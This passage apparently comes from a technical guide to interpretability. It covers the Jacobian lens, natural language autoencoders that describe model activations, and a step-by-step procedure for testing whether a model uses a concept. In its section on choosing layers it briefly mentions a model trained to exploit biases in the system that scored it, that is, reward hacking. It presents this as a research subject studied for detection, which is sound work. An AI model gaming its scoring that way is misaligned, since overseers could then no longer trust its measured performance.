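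The lens can reveal steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the readings from the model's middle layers. When the researchers exchanged how far the activation extends along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

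Another test compared the lens directions with the rest of the activation. The model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the chosen item's lens direction with another item's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

The researchers next took ordinary concept vectors, computed from average activations, and split each into the part that 16 lens directions could express and the remainder. Swapping the first part succeeded in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder, which was much larger, succeeded in only 5%. When the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the lens directions at later layers, swapping the remainder never succeeded.

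Some of this success follows from the method's design, which selects directions that affect which words the model outputs. The spider example is more informative because the model never outputs "spider". It is good evidence that at least some intermediate reasoning uses these directions.

### Present but not used for the task

Another experiment separates a concept's presence from its use more clearly than the other evidence discussed here. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and one of four kinds of task, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings for all four. They then swapped "Spanish" with "French" across the tokens of the question.

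When the model had to name the language, its answer changed to French. When it had to name a famous author who wrote in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The same pattern held across eight passages.

The model must have some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it evidently doesn't need this direction. A claim that the model "used" a concept should therefore name both the direction and the task. If an analyst finds "Spanish" at a token in the continuation task, the concept is present, but that direction isn't the reason the next word is Spanish.

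The model can also use information when the corresponding word is missing from the lens, so a missing word, like a silent latent, is weak evidence that the information is absent. For example, the model could start new lines at about the right width without any number appearing in the readings. When a question asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared at many positions.

The lens also labels each direction with a single token, so it shows "prompt" and "injection" separately and may miss concepts without a short name. The researchers can't interpret some of its readings. The lens directions never account for more than 10% of the activation's variance, so most of what a layer contains lies outside them.

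Readings also varied with depth, from mostly noise in the first third of the model to close to the next token in the last few layers. The estimated useful range is about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, which includes much of the middle but extends well beyond it.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that, in open models, the lens was better than other linear methods at finding features that change slowly over a text and affect the output. It may therefore be better at finding a topic or an intermediate conclusion than a detail that matters at only one token.

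### Natural language autoencoders

A more ambitious approach is to translate the whole activation into a paragraph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

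$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructions explained 60 to 80% of the variance in three Claude models, at a layer two thirds of the way through each.

A description of the activation at the end of the first line of verse, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed the other rhyme words to match. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model at that one position. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention succeeded only about half the time. The plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer.

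The same description contains invented details, including a quotation about "my white jacket" that appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such errors, which further training did not reduce. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

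Another check measured how much each claim helped to rebuild the activation. Removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. These checks cover only claims about the text, which a person can verify, so they don't establish how often the descriptions are right about the model's reasoning.

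A good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is accurate. The model that writes descriptions could write "penguins" for every legal text, and the model that reconstructs activations could learn to turn "penguins" back into the right activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while explaining it wrongly.

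In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B that started from implausible descriptions produced statements that were 99.3% implausible, yet its reconstruction was nearly as accurate as that of one that started from plausible descriptions. These autoencoders usually start from summaries written by Claude, so the quality of those summaries probably matters a great deal.

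Bazzani and Mossing reduced some of the errors by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) instead reconstructs the source text from the activation and has a separate model answer questions about that text. This improved recovery of the general meaning by up to 17.1 percentage points over the best alternative, and recovery of details by up to 9.3 points. An analyst can also inspect the reconstructed text.

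Neither result solves the harder problem of explaining why a model gave a particular answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped much. This may be because an activation contains little information about what the model would have done under other circumstances.

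Describing every token of a long conversation this way is also impractical. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that each activation requires generating hundreds of tokens. For now, the descriptions are best used on a few chosen tokens, to suggest hypotheses that the analyst then tests by other means.

### Choosing a layer, a unit and checks

The best layer depends on the concept, so examining only one middle layer is risky. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from just before the model's midpoint mentioned this general motive, while descriptions from two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, activations from early layers sometimes revealed a secret word more reliably than those from layer 24, the only layer the autoencoder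 had trained on.

A reasonable procedure for a single token is:

1. *State the conclusion to test.* Decide whether it concerns the concept's presence, its source in the text or its use by the model, and write down at least one rival explanation.
2. *Compare several layers.* Try about a quarter, a half and two thirds of the way through the model. Prefer a layer where the concept is readable on fresh examples and where changing it affects the output, even if another layer has a better reconstruction score.
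3. *Choose the unit.* Use a probe for a concept named in advance, SAE latents to search for unknown ones, and turn averages for properties of a whole passage. The Jacobian lens suits concepts that the model could put into a word.
4. *Measure the errors.* Count hits and false alarms on ordinary text, and recalculate how often a firing is correct for the kind of text under study. For an SAE latent, look for a match in a second training run.
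5. *Edit the text.* Replace the suspected source word, keep the rest of the sentence, and compare the result with a similar replacement that should make no difference.
6. *Edit the activation.* Change the concept at this position while keeping the reconstruction error, and compare the effect with a random change of the same size. If nothing happens, repeat the test at other positions and layers before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.
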